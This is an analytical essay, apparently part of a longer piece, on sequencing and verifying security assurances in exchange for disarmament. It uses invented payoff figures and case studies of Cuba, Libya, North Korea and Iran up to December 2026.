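Now suppose the two sides divide the deal into ten equal steps and stop for good if either one cheats. At each step the guarantor can gain only 10 by cheating. Each completed step brings it 3, and a good relationship after the last step is worth another 12, so keeping its word throughout still brings 42. The gain left from keeping its word is smallest before the last step, when it is 15 (3 for that step plus the 12). That is still more than 10, so the guarantor never has a reason to cheat. The same is true of the recipient if its figures are similar.

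Without the 12, the guarantor compares 10 with 3 before the tenth and last step, so it will cheat. The recipient foresees this and refuses to take that step, which makes the ninth step the last. The same reasoning applies to the ninth step and each one before it, so the deal never starts. Real governments rarely reason so far ahead, and they often don't know which step will be the last, so cooperation may survive for a while. But a recipient should still ask what the guarantor will gain from good relations once there is nothing left to dismantle.

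The deal can also fail because some concessions cannot be divided. Suppose four of the ten steps concern a single plant that the recipient can close only as a whole, so the guarantor gains 40 by cheating at that point. If the closure comes after any other step, continuing is worth at most 39 to the guarantor, so it cheats. The deal holds only if the closure comes first, when continuing is worth 42, or 2 more than cheating. A recipient would need to be very confident in its estimates to rely on so small a margin.

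These figures also make disarmament look better than it is in one respect, because they treat each step as a separate trade that is closed once both sides have done their part. But a recipient that has taken nine steps has lost nine-tenths of its programme, and a guarantor that attacks then benefits from all nine. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Before step | Gain from completing the deal | Gain from cheating if each step is separate | Gain from cheating if disarmament accumulates |
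|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 39 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 36 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 33 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 100 |

If the gains accumulate, the guarantor has a reason to cheat from the fourth step on, and the deal breaks down. The later relationship would have to be worth more than 97 to the guarantor, instead of 12, to prevent this. Small steps therefore protect a recipient well if it can stop and recover what it has given up, but poorly if each step leaves it permanently weaker.

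In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (2025), a review of the research, Pauly reports that offering inducements step by step guards against duplicity and can build trust when both sides reciprocate. He adds that the inducements themselves should not shift the balance of power, though disarmament does so regardless.

### Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove them. American-backed exiles had tried to invade the island the year before. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested that Soviet forces would no longer be needed there if the United States declared that it would neither invade Cuba nor support an invasion by others.

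Kennedy accepted the idea the next day but set a sequence. In his *Message to Chairman Khrushchev Calling for Removal of Soviet Missiles From Cuba* (1962), he asked the Soviet Union to remove the weapons under UN supervision and to accept safeguards against their return. The United States would lift the quarantine and give "assurances against an invasion of Cuba" only after the UN had set up adequate arrangements to check compliance. Khrushchev replied on 28 October that he had ordered his officers to dismantle the missiles, and he treated Kennedy's conditional offer as a promise already given.

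Neither leader had obtained the consent of Fidel Castro's government, whose territory the inspectors would have to enter. The UN's acting secretary-general, U Thant, flew to Havana to ask for it. Castro read the transcript of their meeting on television (Castro, 1962, *U.N. Demands of Cuba*). In it, U Thant described a UN team on the ground and a reconnaissance plane carrying a Cuban, a Russian and an American, for the two or three weeks dismantling might take. He said that once this system was working, the United States would state publicly that it had no aggressive intentions and would guarantee Cuba's territorial integrity.

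Castro refused and called the inspections an attempt to humiliate his country. President Osvaldo Dorticós objected specifically to the order and wanted the American guarantee first. He argued that inspection would secure peace for two or three weeks at most, and that the danger of an American attack would then return. Cuba also had five demands that Kennedy's offer did not cover. The University of Toronto's *November 3, 1962* lists them as an end to the economic blockade, to subversion, to raids by exiles and to violations of Cuban airspace, and the return of the American base at Guantánamo Bay.

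According to the summary of his speech in *Cable from Dutch Embassy, Havana* (Boissevain, 1962), Castro suggested that if the UN accepted the American guarantee, it could also accept, without inspection, the Soviet promise to withdraw the weapons. He had a fair point about consistency, because nobody was proposing to inspect American intentions. But the Soviet Union had just lied about the missiles, and inspectors could count them.

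The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba without inspections on land. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, an overview of the official American documents, shows how the Soviet position then weakened. American warships drew alongside the departing ships to photograph their cargo, and by 8 November Soviet negotiators reported that all 42 missiles had left. Kennedy meanwhile insisted that the Soviet Union also withdraw its Il-28 bombers. Khrushchev protested that this was a new demand, but on 20 November he agreed to withdraw them within about a month, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine.

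By then the Soviet Union had little left to trade. Kennedy's advisers generally agreed that day that Khrushchev should not get a formal pledge, since he had not insisted on one. John McCloy, one of the American negotiators in New York, thought the Soviet Union had earned it. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, replied that 42 missiles and 30 bombers were not much of a concession, and that Cuba would get its pledge when the United States got real verification. On 21 November Kennedy dropped the demand for inspections on the ground but kept the right to invade if civil war broke out in Cuba, if Cuba backed guerrillas elsewhere in Latin America, or if the weapons returned.

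The public version was almost as guarded. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1962) said there would be peace in the Caribbean if the weapons stayed out "under adequate verification and safeguards" and Cuba did not export "aggressive Communist purposes". In a reply reprinted in The Militant, the Cuban government objected that any uprising in Latin America could now serve as a pretext for an attack, and concluded that "flimsier guarantees would be difficult to imagine".

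Talks on a formal text continued into December. McCloy told the Soviet side that the United States would make a "solemn declaration" at the UN but would not sign a pledge, because a signed pledge would be a treaty requiring the Senate's consent. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy, complained that the American draft expressed an intention rather than a commitment. The negotiators never agreed on a text, and the two governments decided to tell U Thant so in a joint letter.

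On 11 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet Union had already kept its side of the bargain, early and openly, whereas Kennedy's commitments were "of a long-term nature" and he could not demonstrate them as clearly. Khrushchev hoped the commitments would outlast Kennedy's presidency. He asked Kennedy to remove the reservations and register the commitments with the UN, but by then Khrushchev had already given up his best means of insisting on this.

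The pledge still lasted for years. In June 1963 Kennedy approved a covert programme against Castro that assumed the United States would not invade, and Lyndon Johnson kept to the same conditional position. In August 1970 a Soviet diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, asked Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, to confirm the understanding. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1970), Vorontsov said an oral statement would be enough. Although an American memo from that year called the understanding implicit and "never formally buttoned down", Kissinger reaffirmed it on 7 August. According to his account, in a scan released by the CIA, the United States would not use military force to change Cuba's system of government.

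Soon afterwards the Soviet Union began construction at the port of Cienfuegos, apparently for submarines. In a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told Nixon he had informed the Soviet ambassador that he considered the work a violation, but that the United States would treat the matter as a training exercise if the ships left. Both governments were still using an unwritten bargain to restrain each other eight years after they made it.

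The United States has not invaded Cuba since the crisis, but in 2026 an invasion became a real possibility. *Is the United States on the Verge of Military Intervention in Cuba* (LeoGrande and Kornbluh, 2026) describes a campaign that began in January, when American forces seized Venezuela's president. Washington then cut off Cuba's Venezuelan oil and in May indicted former president Raúl Castro. On 26 September Donald Trump predicted a deal and said he did not think he would need the military (*Trump rules out military action on Cuba*, Jamaica Observer, 2026). Four weeks later he told a rally that warships returning from the Iran war could stop at Cuba (*Trump at South Florida rally revives the idea of military intervention*, WPTV, 2026). On 12 November he said he would "certainly consider" a short campaign (*Trump Considers Possible Military Action Against Cuba*, Delgado, 2026).

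The Ron Paul Institute's *Will Trump Break JFK's Agreement on Cuba?* (2026) asks whether such an attack would violate Kennedy's 1962 promise. Washington could answer that nobody ever met his conditions and that the Soviet Union, to which he made the promise, no longer exists. The 1970 statement is harder to dismiss, since it ruled out using force for the purpose now under discussion. But Kissinger made it privately to a Soviet diplomat, so Cuba has no signed text to cite.

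It is hard to say how much the US pledge not to invade Cuba contributed to six decades without an invasion. An occupation would have been difficult, and the Soviet Union could have responded in Berlin or tried to bring missiles back. The Soviet leverage disappeared in 1991, and the United States still did not invade, which suggests that it had little wish to. The case is better evidence about order, because Khrushchev disarmed first and the United States never gave the formal assurance.

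### Libya

On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Qaddafi's government in Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. President George W. Bush replied that the United States would return Libya's good faith as it took these steps. The three governments did not sign a treaty on Libya's security.

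Libya and the United States carried out the bargain in stages. In January 2004 an American aircraft collected centrifuge parts, uranium hexafluoride and missile guidance equipment, and in February Washington lifted its ban on travel to Libya. In March a ship took away most of the remaining nuclear equipment, and in April Washington ended most trade sanctions. Libya had largely finished dismantling its nuclear programme by September. The United States restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism the following month.

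At first the two sides alternated, with rewards following Libya's steps within weeks, but Libya finished its part well before the guarantors finished theirs. Britain added a small written assurance in June 2006, promising to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and his forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. On 17 March the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. American, British and French forces began air strikes two days later, and NATO took over the campaign. It continued until rebels captured and killed Qaddafi in October.

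On one reading, the guarantors broke their word to Libya. Jentleson and Whytock found that Qaddafi disarmed only after Washington reassured him about regime change, which supports this view, and Pauly counts Libya among the victims of broken assurances. North Korea's foreign ministry went further in March 2011, claiming that the United States had used a "guarantee of security" to coax Libya into disarming and had then attacked it.

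On the other reading, the United States promised only to stop trying to overthrow Qaddafi over his weapons and his support for terrorism, and it kept that promise for seven years. It never promised to stand aside if he turned his army on his own people. France, which pressed hard for the air strikes, had not been a party to the 2003 bargain.

The narrower reading fits the public record better, and there is no good evidence that Bush or the British prime minister, Tony Blair, planned a betrayal. But another recipient would find little comfort in that reading, because it implies that the assurance had an important limit that nobody had written down and that the guarantors defined after Libya had disarmed. Many governments also thought that NATO had gone beyond protecting civilians when it kept bombing until the regime fell.

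Keeping the nuclear programme would probably not have saved Qaddafi, because most of the centrifuge equipment was still in crates in 2003 and Libya was years away from a bomb. A government with a more advanced programme has more to lose by disarming first. Moving in small steps gave Libya some protection in 2004, when each side could still stop. By 2011 Libya had nothing left to withhold, as in the table's last column, where the guarantor's gain from cheating accumulates.

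Other governments drew different lessons from Libya. Pauly points out that North Korea cites it as a reason never to give up nuclear weapons, but that Iran still made a nuclear deal in 2015. A bad precedent evidently makes agreement harder but does not rule it out.

### North Korea

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, set out a long sequence of alternating steps. North Korea would freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon within a month and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, and the supply of two modern reactors less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003. North Korea would have to satisfy inspectors about its past production of plutonium before it received the key nuclear components for the new reactors. It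 would finish dismantling its old plants only when the new ones were complete.

The order suited a cautious recipient, since North Korea could reverse a freeze. The assurance was less well placed. Under the agreement, the United States "will provide formal assurances" against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, but the text sets no date for them and does not tie them to any particular step. Washington does not seem to have issued a separate document. In October 2000 the two governments declared that neither would have hostile intent towards the other, and fifteen months later President Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil".

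Pauly notes that some analysts blame the agreement's failure on slow progress with the promised reactors, but that North Korea cheated anyway. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002, and North Korea had been secretly seeking the means to enrich uranium. After American officials confronted it that October, the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. By February it had restarted the reactor it had kept frozen for eight years.

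Six governments tried again in Beijing in September 2005. In their joint statement, North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the United States affirmed that it had "no intention to attack or invade" the country with nuclear or conventional weapons. This assurance was better for North Korea than the 1994 one because it took effect immediately and covered conventional force, but it described only a present intention. The parties would carry out the rest by the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action".

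The statement did not specify which action came first. Within a day, North Korea said it would not give up its weapons until it received a modern reactor, and the United States said it would discuss one only after disarmament. American pressure on a bank in Macau had also led to a freeze on about $25 million of North Korean money, and North Korea stayed away from the talks for about a year. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

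A more detailed timetable in 2007 worked for longer. North Korea shut down Yongbyon and received fuel oil, then began to disable the plants in return for more. In June 2008 it handed over a declaration of its plutonium programme and blew up the reactor's cooling tower. The United States removed it from the terrorism list that October. The talks broke down in December over written rules for verification, especially the right to take samples. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors in April 2009 and carried out a second test in May.

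The exchange lasted as long as the steps were small and fairly easy to reverse. It stopped at a full and checkable declaration, which was hard to divide into smaller steps. The declaration would have shown the United States what North Korea had and where, and North Korea could not have taken that information back. This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that North Korea wanted the oil and never intended to give up the bomb, and the sequence of events alone doesn't show which is right.

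In Singapore in June 2018, Trump committed to "provide security guarantees" and Kim Jong Un reaffirmed his commitment to the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". Their joint statement put both promises in one sentence but set no order or deadline for them and defined neither. Each side took steps that it could mostly reverse quickly. Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea, and Kim had already stopped nuclear and long-range missile tests and blown up tunnels at his test site.

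The two governments still disagreed about the order. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, had proposed the "Libya model", with rapid disarmament at the start, and a senior North Korean official had angrily rejected it. When Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close Yongbyon if the UN lifted its most damaging sanctions. Pauly describes the American offer as sanctions relief, aid and investment in return for denuclearisation, with the sanctions staying in place otherwise. Kim saw closing Yongbyon as a large first step, but Trump thought it left too much of the arsenal outside the deal, and they parted without an agreement.

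North Korea entered 2026 with an arsenal that outsiders put at roughly 50 warheads. A 2022 law defines the country as a nuclear power, and Kim Jong Un said in September 2025 that he would talk to Washington only if it dropped its demand for denuclearisation. North Korea also falls outside the standing American assurance, which covers only compliant NPT parties, so any promise to it would need its own text, and the guarantor would be making that promise to an armed state. The American seizure of Venezuela's president and the war with Iran have presumably made Kim even less willing to disarm first.

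South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, wants to begin with a freeze. Pauly thinks this is wise and recommends setting aside references to denuclearisation for now, since threatening to harm North Korea unless it disarms undermines the assurance that it will be safe if it doesn't attack. He would also revive the two Koreas' 2018 military agreement, which included no-fly zones and the mutual removal of guard posts. Under these measures, both sides give up the same kinds of things, and each can quickly see whether the other has done so.

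### What each side can afford to do first

A cautious recipient can move first if it could reverse the step before the guarantor could exploit it. For example, it can stop tests, seal a reactor or admit inspectors. North Korea's 1994 freeze met this standard, but Libya's surrender of its centrifuge equipment did not. The recipient can also start by giving up a weapon of little use to it, as Ukraine arguably did around the time of the Budapest Memorandum. But a freeze leaves the guarantor exposed to a quick restart, so the guarantor will probably offer less for it than for dismantlement.

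Simultaneous exchange works better for objects than for promises. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, but denied that this was a trade. The United States had dismantled them by the end of April 1963. Although this promise was secret and unwritten, the Soviet Union could observe its fulfillment, whereas no single event could fulfill the American pledge not to invade Cuba.

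A guarantor can safely give its assurance before the other side disarms more often than it tends to admit. Issuing an assurance does not require it to scrap any weapons, and it can include a clause that suspends the promise if the recipient misses a deadline. It loses some bargaining power and may suffer politically. Kennedy did not want to "build up Castro with a no invasion pledge", in his words. But American aircraft were already watching Cuba for new missiles, so he could have tied a formal pledge to what they found. He insisted on UN inspectors, whom Castro would not admit, and so kept a reason to withhold the pledge even as he accepted other means of verification.

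Before the recipient takes any step it cannot reverse, the two sides should therefore settle the text, including its exceptions, and the guarantor should obtain any approval it needs from its legislature. McCloy brought up the Senate after the Soviet missiles had gone, when the Soviet Union could do little about it. Because promises are so easy to make, the guarantor also has to provide something early that it cannot take back, such as delivered fuel or the removal of weapons from the region. Suspending military exercises helps for a while but is about as easy to reverse as the promise itself.

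A concession that the recipient can neither divide nor reverse remains the hardest to place in the sequence. With the invented figures, the recipient does best to make it first, when the guarantor still has most to gain from continuing. But those figures apply to a recipient that knows what the guarantor wants. A recipient that is unsure would rather observe the guarantor's conduct over many small steps, and by the time it has seen enough, the guarantor may have little left to gain. One partial remedy is to store the dismantled parts in a third country that would return them after a breach, if that country can withstand pressure from the guarantor. If no such country exists, the recipient may do better to stop at a freeze and accept the smaller reward.

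## Checking compliance and withdrawing the promise

A guarantor makes its assurance conditional on compliance to give the recipient a reason to keep the agreement. This works only if the promise holds while the recipient complies and lapses if the recipient does not.

An invented example shows why both halves of the guarantee matter. Suppose a recipient would lose 100 if attacked and gain 20 from a secret weapons programme. If the guarantor attacks 5 per cent of recipients that comply and 60 per cent of those that cheat, cheating adds 55 to the expected loss, which outweighs the gain, so the recipient complies. If the guarantor instead attacks half of the recipients that comply, cheating adds only 10, and the recipient does better to cheat. The same is true if the guarantor attacks only 5 per cent of compliant recipients but overlooks most violations and attacks only 15 per cent of cheats.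 The recipient's choice depends on the gap between the risk of attack if it complies and the risk if it cheats. The guarantor can widen that gap by sparing compliant states more reliably as well as by threatening cheats more severely.

A guarantor may break its promise to a compliant recipient because its government changes, it has other grievances or it misreads the evidence. It may also keep its promise to a recipient that cheats because it needs that recipient for something else. From 1985, American law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this through 1989, while Pakistan was helping the United States arm rebels against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Bush stopped certifying it in 1990, after Soviet troops had left. The law concerned aid, not a security assurance, but it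 gave Pakistan little reason to stop its nuclear programme while the United States needed its help.

A negative assurance is also hard to withdraw in part, unlike aid, which a guarantor can cut by a tenth. The guarantor therefore needs other penalties for small violations, which is one reason agreements with Iran have relied mostly on sanctions.

### Who decides that there has been a breach

British and American policy leaves this decision to the guarantor. That is quick, and the guarantor can use intelligence it would not share with anyone else. But the guarantor may gain if the promise lapses. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that IAEA inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and the United States invaded less than two weeks later. A recipient that remembers this will not expect a clean inspection record to protect it.

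An inspectorate knows the facts better than the guarantor and has less to gain from the outcome. At the IAEA, though, inspectors only report what they find, and a board of 35 governments votes on whether it amounts to non-compliance. Inspectors often have to report that they cannot tell. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) describes an inability to verify that nuclear material is still in peaceful use as a gap in control, not evidence of diversion. If the guarantor treats the gap as proof, an honest recipient can lose its protection over missing records, but if it ignores the gap, a recipient that is cheating can keep its protection by shutting inspectors out.

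The Security Council can impose penalties that bind every state, but because of the veto it will not find any of its five permanent members or their allies at fault.

A recipient would probably trust an independent arbiter most, such as a panel with one member from each side and a neutral chair. But that independence makes a powerful guarantor unlikely to let the panel decide when it may use force. It would be more realistic for inspectors to establish the facts, the panel to say whether they amount to a serious breach, and the guarantor to choose its response. The guarantor could still act against the panel's opinion, but other governments would know that it had done so.

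### False alarms

Even an impartial inspectorate makes mistakes. In another invented example, one party in ten cheats in a given year, and inspectors raise an alarm about 90 per cent of the parties that cheat and 5 per cent of those that are honest. Of 1,000 parties, 100 cheat, and 90 of them set off an alarm. So do 45 of the 900 honest parties. A third of the 135 alarms therefore concern parties that have done nothing wrong.

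An honest party's risk of having set off a false alarm grows with time. It has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one for a year, but only a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of avoiding one for ten years. If the guarantor withdraws its promise at the first alarm, an honest recipient has a 40 per cent chance of losing it within a decade. Some recipients might then keep a secret programme as insurance.

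The table compares this rule with three that wait longer before withdrawing the promise. If the guarantor allows time to correct, 80 per cent of honest parties are assumed to clear up the alarm, for instance by opening a suspect building, and 10 per cent of cheats are assumed to hide the evidence. A second team of inspectors has the same error rates as the first. If both teams rely on the same intelligence, the second repeats half of the first team's false alarms.

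| The guarantor withdraws its promise after | Share of withdrawals that hit honest parties | Honest party's risk over ten years | Share of cheats that lose the promise in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 33% | 40% | 90% |
| An alarm that the party fails to clear up in time | 10% | 10% | 81% |
| An alarm that an independent second team confirms | 3% | 2% | 81% |
| An alarm that a second team confirms from the same intelligence | 22% | 22% | 81% |

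Requiring a second, independent finding prevents nearly all mistaken withdrawals, but much of the benefit disappears if both teams rely on the same informant. The slower rules miss more cheats in any one year, but a party that cheats for two years still has about a 96 per cent chance of losing the promise under each of them. The delay is therefore acceptable if a bomb takes more than two years to build.

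The figures also support graduated responses. When a third of alarms are false, the guarantor's first response should be reversible, such as pausing a payment. The guarantor should keep the assurance in force until somebody has confirmed the alarm and the recipient has had a chance to respond.

The calculation assumes that errors in different years are unrelated. But a building that inspectors misunderstand may cause a false alarm every year, so a few honest parties would have most of the false alarms and the rest would face less risk than the table shows. Allowing time to correct a problem also helps only a recipient that can safely open the building to inspectors. A recipient that expects the guarantor to use the inspectors' report to choose targets may refuse even if it has nothing to hide.

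### The 2015 agreement with Iran

In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent a weapon normally needs, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb if it broke the limits.

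Sanctions relief depended on inspection. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed these steps, and the main nuclear sanctions ended the same day. Inspectors then had daily access to the enrichment plants, and there was a procedure for settling disputes over access to other sites within 24 days. The parties also gave Iran time to correct minor violations. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, and each time it shipped some abroad to get back under the limit.

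In the agreement, the other parties promised Iran relief from sanctions but did not promise not to attack it. Iran could only hope that nobody would bomb a programme under such close inspection.

If Iran seriously broke the agreement, the others could restore the UN sanctions through snapback, the automatic return of a penalty after a complaint unless a body votes to stop it. It worked as follows:

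1. A party complained to a joint commission of all the parties, which had 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers could take another 15 days. Alongside or instead of this, a party could ask a three-member board, with one independent member, for a non-binding opinion.
3. The commission had 5 days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complainant was still dissatisfied and thought the violation significant, it could notify the Security Council.
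5. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution that kept the relief in place. If it did not, the old sanctions returned.

The last step reversed the usual effect of the veto. Russia or China could normally have blocked new sanctions on Iran, but here the United States, Britain or France could block the resolution Iran needed. The procedure took about 65 days, far less than the year Iran would have needed to make the material for a bomb.

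Snapback dealt well with the danger that sanctions relief would continue after Iran cheated. It gave an honest Iran much less protection, since the complainant did not have to prove its case to anyone. The UN sanctions could only return as a whole, so the penalty could not be scaled to the violation. Snapback also imposed no penalty on the United States if it broke its commitments, and Iran's remedy in that case was to stop keeping its own.

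### The American withdrawal and Iran's breaches

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement. The next day the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

Trump objected mostly to the terms. Some limits would expire after ten or fifteen years, and the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. Israel, which was not a party, had opposed the agreement for similar reasons. A week before Trump withdrew, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had presented stolen Iranian documents about weapons work, most of it from before 2004, as proof that Iran had lied about its past. The objections were serious, but a guarantor that withdraws because it dislikes the terms removes the recipient's reason to comply. Britain, France and Germany thought the agreement was working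 and tried to preserve it, though their companies mostly left Iran to avoid American penalties.

Iran kept to the limits for about a year. It then broke them one at a time, claiming that the agreement allowed it to respond to the American sanctions. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level. It reached 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021, cut back the inspectors' access in February and reached 60 per cent in April. The gradual pace fits Iran's claim that it was applying pressure to recover sanctions relief. But uranium enriched to 60 per cent is a short technical step from weapons grade, and Iran had no convincing civilian use for so much of it.

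In August 2020 the United States tried to start snapback itself. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that a country that had left the agreement could not invoke snapback, and the attempt had no practical effect outside American law. This was a rare case in which other governments stopped a guarantor from judging a breach after its own withdrawal, but they could not make it restore the relief it had promised.

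### The strikes of 2025 and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. According to a later IAEA report, as published by the Iranian site Tabnak, the finding concerned Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan the same day. Libnanews reports that inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the facility was.

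Netanyahu said Israel had to act because Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and was taking steps to turn it into weapons. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Israel may have had better information, and it would bear most of the risk if it waited and was wrong. Still, Israel attacked a day after the board's finding, so Iran had no time to correct anything. The United States joined the attack on 22 June and struck three nuclear sites.

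The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and in early July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The attacks badly damaged Iran's plants, but they also left inspectors unable to account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

Britain, France and Germany started snapback on 28 August. They offered to delay it for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Their right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October, so they had to act soon or lose it. Iran agreed new inspection procedures with Grossi in Cairo on 9 September, but the three governments did not think this was enough. The Council failed to pass the resolution needed to keep the relief, and the UN sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the step as unlawful, partly because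 the Europeans had not delivered the trade they had promised after 2018.

The three European governments had a good factual case for snapback, since Iran was far over every important limit. But Iran had already lost most of the American sanctions relief and had just been attacked, so snapback could take little more away. In November the IAEA's board demanded that Iran account for its uranium, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

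### War and a promise not to attack

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck Israel and Gulf states and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas had passed. After a ceasefire in April and an American blockade of Iranian ports, Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June.

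In the *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (Iran Watch, 2026), the United States, Iran and "their allies in the current war" declared the fighting over. The two states also promised not to attack each other again and not to use or threaten force. This assurance was much broader than the standing American one because it also covered conventional weapons. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed in principle to, at a minimum, dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. A final deal was to follow within 60 days, backed by a binding Security Council resolution.

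The memorandum was much weaker on compliance. The parties agreed to set up "an executive mechanism" to monitor compliance, but did not say who would sit on it, what would count as a breach or how disputes would be settled. Iran promised to leave its nuclear programme as it was, but inspectors could not check this because they had no access to the bombed plants. *Trust, Then Verify Later* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) judged the text stronger than the leaked draft, but as its title suggests, the promises came before the means to verify them.

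The first dispute came within eight days. The memorandum called for safe passage through the strait and talks with Oman about its future administration. Iran took this as permission to control the traffic, and objected to an alternative route supervised by the American military. On 25 June an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship. According to Michigan Public's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026), the United States bombed missile and radar sites the next day, and Iran later attacked Kuwait and Bahrain.

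After a short pause, three more ships came under attack in early July. Qatar and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. The United States struck more than 80 targets and cancelled the waiver that let Iran sell oil. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, sets out both governments' arguments in *U.S.–Iran Ceasefire Under Severe Strain as Fighting Returns to the Persian Gulf*. Iran said that the cancellation violated Article 10 of the memorandum and that the strikes violated Articles 1 and 2. American officials called the agreement performance-based, meaning Iran would receive its benefits only if it kept its commitments and left shipping alone. On 8 July Trump said the accord was "over" (Burke and Tamsut 2026, *Iran war*).

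Better inspection would not have prevented this by itself. An inquiry could have established who attacked the three ships, but the governments also disagreed about who was entitled to direct traffic through the strait, and only an arbiter or a clearer text could have settled that. Each government treated its own interpretation as grounds for using force. The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026) includes an American description of the agreement as giving Washington "a dial", presumably to adjust relief to Iran's conduct. That would suit graduated responses, but the United States bombed Iran before it changed the oil waiver.

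The memorandum was also weak because it covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Hezbollah, an armed group allied with Iran, but Israel had not signed it. From Israel's point of view, two other governments had given up its right to fight an enemy on its border. A joint American-Iranian "de-confliction cell" was supposed to oversee the halt to fighting in Lebanon. The Week's *US, Iran to set up ‘de-confliction cell’ on Lebanon* (2026) noted that the cell's link to Israel was uncertain, since Israel insisted on freedom to act against Hezbollah. Iran counted Israel's continued operations in Lebanon as American violations.

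### Positions at the start of December 2026

The parties had reached no new agreement by the start of December. On 29 November Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said there was nothing new in the talks and that Iran's "two-day plan" was still on offer. Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi* reports that under this plan the United States would lift its blockade and sanctions, and Iran would reopen the strait within 48 hours. Iran's parliamentary speaker has set seven conditions for any negotiation. Asianet Newsable's *Araghchi Stresses Iran Two-Day Proposal Still on the Table for US* lists among Iran's demands the release of frozen funds, an end to hostilities on all fronts and a formal declaration that the war is over. Araghchi added that Trump's signature was already on many of them.

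Iran also wants a firmer promise. In an interview with the state newspaper *Iran* in November, Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later and the war resumed. Press TV's *Without a binding ‘no aggression, no threat’ US guarantee, no war-ending deal* (2026), an August commentary on Iranian state television's website, demanded a binding, enforceable American commitment that would also protect Iran's allies. A Middle Eastern official told *The Wall Street Journal* that Iran would seek explicit assurances against another Israeli attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *ISRAEL ATTACK GUARANTEE*. These demands leave open who would enforce the promise against the United States or Israel. Araghchi also insists that the enriched uranium stay in Iran, although UA.News' *Iran wants guarantees that talks with the US are serious* mentions dilution under IAEA supervision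 as a possible compromise.

The American government says that Iran wants a deal but not an acceptable one. On 20 November Trump told reporters he wanted "a real deal, not a fake deal", and said he would attack again because Iran could not be allowed to have a nuclear weapon. *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (JNS, 2026) reports these remarks, along with a CBS story that the United States and Israel were considering a new offensive. The threat may be meant to make Iran accept a deal, but it also makes any promise not to attack harder to believe, as Pauly's theory would predict.

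Israel mainly argues that promises and inspections failed to stop Iran from accumulating near-weapons-grade uranium, and that it cannot risk its survival on new ones. This is a strong argument against relying on Iran's word but a weaker one for using force, because after two bombing campaigns nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is.

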